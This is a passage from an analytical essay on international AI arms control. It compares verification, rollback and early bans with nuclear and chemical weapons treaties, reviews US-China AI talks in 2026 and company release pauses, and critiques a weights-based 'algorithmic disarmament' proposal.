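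Governments also used rollback when prevention failed. Export controls did not keep Khan's centrifuges out of Libya, but within three months in 2004 the Americans and British took away nearly everything his network had delivered. If a thief copies a model's weights, nobody can be confident of recovering every copy. Governments could limit the chips available to run the model, and software firms could fix the flaws it might exploit. The stolen model would also soon fall behind newer ones, though it could still do harm.

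Successful disarmament also sets an example. South Africa showed that a government could dismantle a working arsenal and be better received abroad afterwards. Losing such examples matters less for AI diplomacy, because people now cite Libya and Ukraine as reasons to keep weapons. A state could still set an example with AI by destroying chips in front of foreign inspectors, or by letting them into its data centres before its rivals did.

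### Why agreements would have to come earlier

If governments cannot remove a capability later, they have to agree on limits before anyone has it. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would halt large training runs, give this as a main reason not to wait. If just running a model could cause a catastrophe, they argue, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and controls on inference "would require more invasive measures".

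Inspectors can look for large training runs at a limited number of big sites. But to be sure that nobody was running the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples, they would have to visit ordinary server rooms across a country and perhaps examine customers' private work.

The same problem arises with a model that could do much of AI research. Its owner could use it to find training methods that need fewer chips, and those methods would weaken every limit on hardware.

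Waiting also makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, that chips keep spreading, and that governments which probably have no large secret AI sites today may build some once they see the military value. Using the older estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, they conclude that the smallest chip cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. If 16 chips is the right limit now, it would be about five next year and two the year after. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong and might be impossible.

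A compute ceiling that looks strict when talks open could be loose by the time anyone signs. Negotiators needed about 20 months to get from the interim nuclear agreement with Iran in 2013 to the final one in 2015. Over 20 months, the FLOP needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 6 at the threefold annual rate, and about 20 at the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

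Governments have sometimes banned weapons early. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind soldiers. Few commanders wanted these weapons, and no economy depended on them. An early halt to AI training would require governments to give up large benefits to prevent a harm that nobody has yet measured. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building and moving to the full agreement in stages.

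It may already be too late to reach an agreement on some abilities before models are trained to have them. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so an agreement on hacking would now have to deal with models that people already run. An agreement reached before training can apply only to abilities that no model yet has.

### The case that the loss is modest

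Nuclear diplomacy has mostly managed without states giving up their arsenals. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Only one country has dismantled an arsenal it built itself, and three sent back weapons they had inherited. More than 180 states have promised under the NPT not to acquire any, and most never tried to. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades negotiating limits on their arsenals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) credits these agreements with curbing missile defences, reducing the number of warheads on each missile and eliminating whole classes of nuclear weapons.

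Nuclear diplomats have recently sought even less. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia, met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). One could reasonably conclude that AI diplomats would lose a tool that nuclear diplomats rarely used, and would keep prevention and caps, which achieved most of the results in nuclear diplomacy.

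Full rollback has been rare, but ceilings have often required partial rollback. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. A ceiling below what a state already has works only if the other side can verify that the excess is gone.

The superpowers verified their arms treaties by checking what was easy to see. They counted missiles, silos and bombers, much as AI inspectors might count chips, but no treaty has ever made them verify the dismantling of each other's warheads. The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors used an instrument that told them apart by the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz note that nobody has a comparable instrument for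 AI. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a model, but their findings are not yet conclusive enough for experts on both sides to accept.

Governments could therefore agree to keep fewer chips than they now own, since inspectors can watch a crew destroy the excess. A verifiable limit on models could apply only to models that nobody has trained yet. The loss is modest for governments that agree early, but serious for one that starts negotiating after its rival has the model it fears.

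### A ban that left the knowledge alone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows that a ban can work without erasing knowledge. German chemists first made the nerve agent sarin in 1938, and many ordinary chemical plants handle related substances. The convention bars states from making, holding or using chemical weapons but lets them keep their chemists and factories. The ban covers every toxic chemical unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or pest control, and in an amount that suits that purpose. An AI treaty could borrow this rule, because it regulates a technology with many uses by purpose and quantity instead of by a fixed list.

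The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared stocks and chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

Some members cheated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators appointed by the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible. That September the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Less than six months later somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The United States has since accused Russian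 forces of using a choking agent in Ukraine.

Libya also cheated on the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2004, soon after announcing that it would give up its weapons of mass destruction, and declared a stock of mustard gas. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared more mustard gas and several hundred munitions that his officials had hidden. Gaddafi had kept part of his chemical arsenal for seven years, even though inspectors had removed Libya's centrifuges.

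Most members still obey the ban, partly because chemical weapons are not very useful to a modern army. Wind scatters them, and masks and suits protect trained soldiers. Their use also leaves evidence that doctors can find in victims and laboratories can find in soil. A state that used a forbidden AI model to break into a network might leave no evidence of which model it had used, or even of which state was responsible. Commanders who gave up sarin without much regret would also miss frontier AI much more.

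The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but members have been reluctant to do so, and none did in the treaty's first 25 years. The drafters of an AI agreement should probably make surprise visits routine, so that asking for one does not amount to an accusation.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but neither has publicly proposed that anyone give up a model. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue covers more than the hypothetical systems that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,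 noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

War on the Rocks (2026), a website on military affairs, points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and are not arms control. It compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid accidental conflict. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Americans used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. President Barack Obama used a successor system in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

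A hotline would be useful if nobody can recall a stolen model. A government that discovered a theft could warn its rival at once, so that both could protect their networks. Neither government has said the channel is for this.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the same day that technical-level talks had taken place but that there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

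Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments' accounts of what they agreed differ at both summits.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents | More dialogue on AI, joint efforts against misuse, and human control of AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved, and "joint guardrails" to follow | Closer coordination on AI safety risks, and human control of AI |

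The American account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), contains no limits on military systems. The Czech site Centrum.cz asked in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

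In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a similar rule, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new rule covers more military decisions, but neither would be easy to check, because a human could take only seconds to approve whatever a machine recommended.

Trump did not describe the guardrails he promised or say when they would be ready. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). His government had tightened its controls on advanced chips three days before the summit. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in the same article, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, which seems a fair reading. On that reading, the chip controls, which might help to enforce a joint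 limit on AI, currently serve the competition that makes such a limit hard to negotiate.

Britain hopes to bring in more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on an AI safety "pact" at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report relayed by Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Few people know what the pact would contain, and it would need American and Chinese approval.

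### When companies pause

Companies have voluntarily stopped some AI work, which can look like rollback from outside. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers but does not require the company to delete anything, so it is easy to reverse. Anthropic could restore Fable and Mythos after the June shutdown because it had kept the weights.

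A company that pauses training refrains from making something new. Pausing a release is weaker restraint, because the model already exists and the company's staff may still be able to use it. Customers can tell that a service is offline but not what the company runs internally.

A developer also has good reasons to keep a model that worries it, because its researchers may need the weights to find out what went wrong and test a repair. A government that wanted companies to delete such models would have to decide who should keep a copy for study, and it would then have to guard that copy.

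### "Algorithmic disarmament"

A 2026 proposal uses the word disarmament for something closer to licensing. Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, want international rules to focus on model weights and training records instead of hardware. They would sort models into legal tiers with a risk score:

*R* = *α* log₁₀(*C*) + *βD* + *γA*

Here *C* is the amount of computing, *D* is how sensitive the data are, *A* is how far the system acts on its own, and *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much each counts. An international oversight body would audit the models. Developers would use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, to prove that a model met the rules while keeping its weights secret. Watermarks would help auditors identify models.

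Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to protect state secrets during inspections, a problem that nuclear inspectors also faced when they examined warheads. But a proof covers only the model that a state submits.

As training methods improved, models with the same score would also become more capable. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with about 86 times less computing. If the two models had equal data sensitivity and autonomy, Kimi K2.5 would score about 1.9*α* lower despite being about as capable. The oversight body would have to keep revising the tiers or base them on capability tests.

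The proposal might work well for military systems that governments are willing to declare, since an auditor could check a declared targeting system without learning its secrets. But it moves inspection from chips, which inspectors can count, to weights, which are easy to copy, so a state that wants to cheat could register one model, pass every audit, and keep a better, unregistered one.
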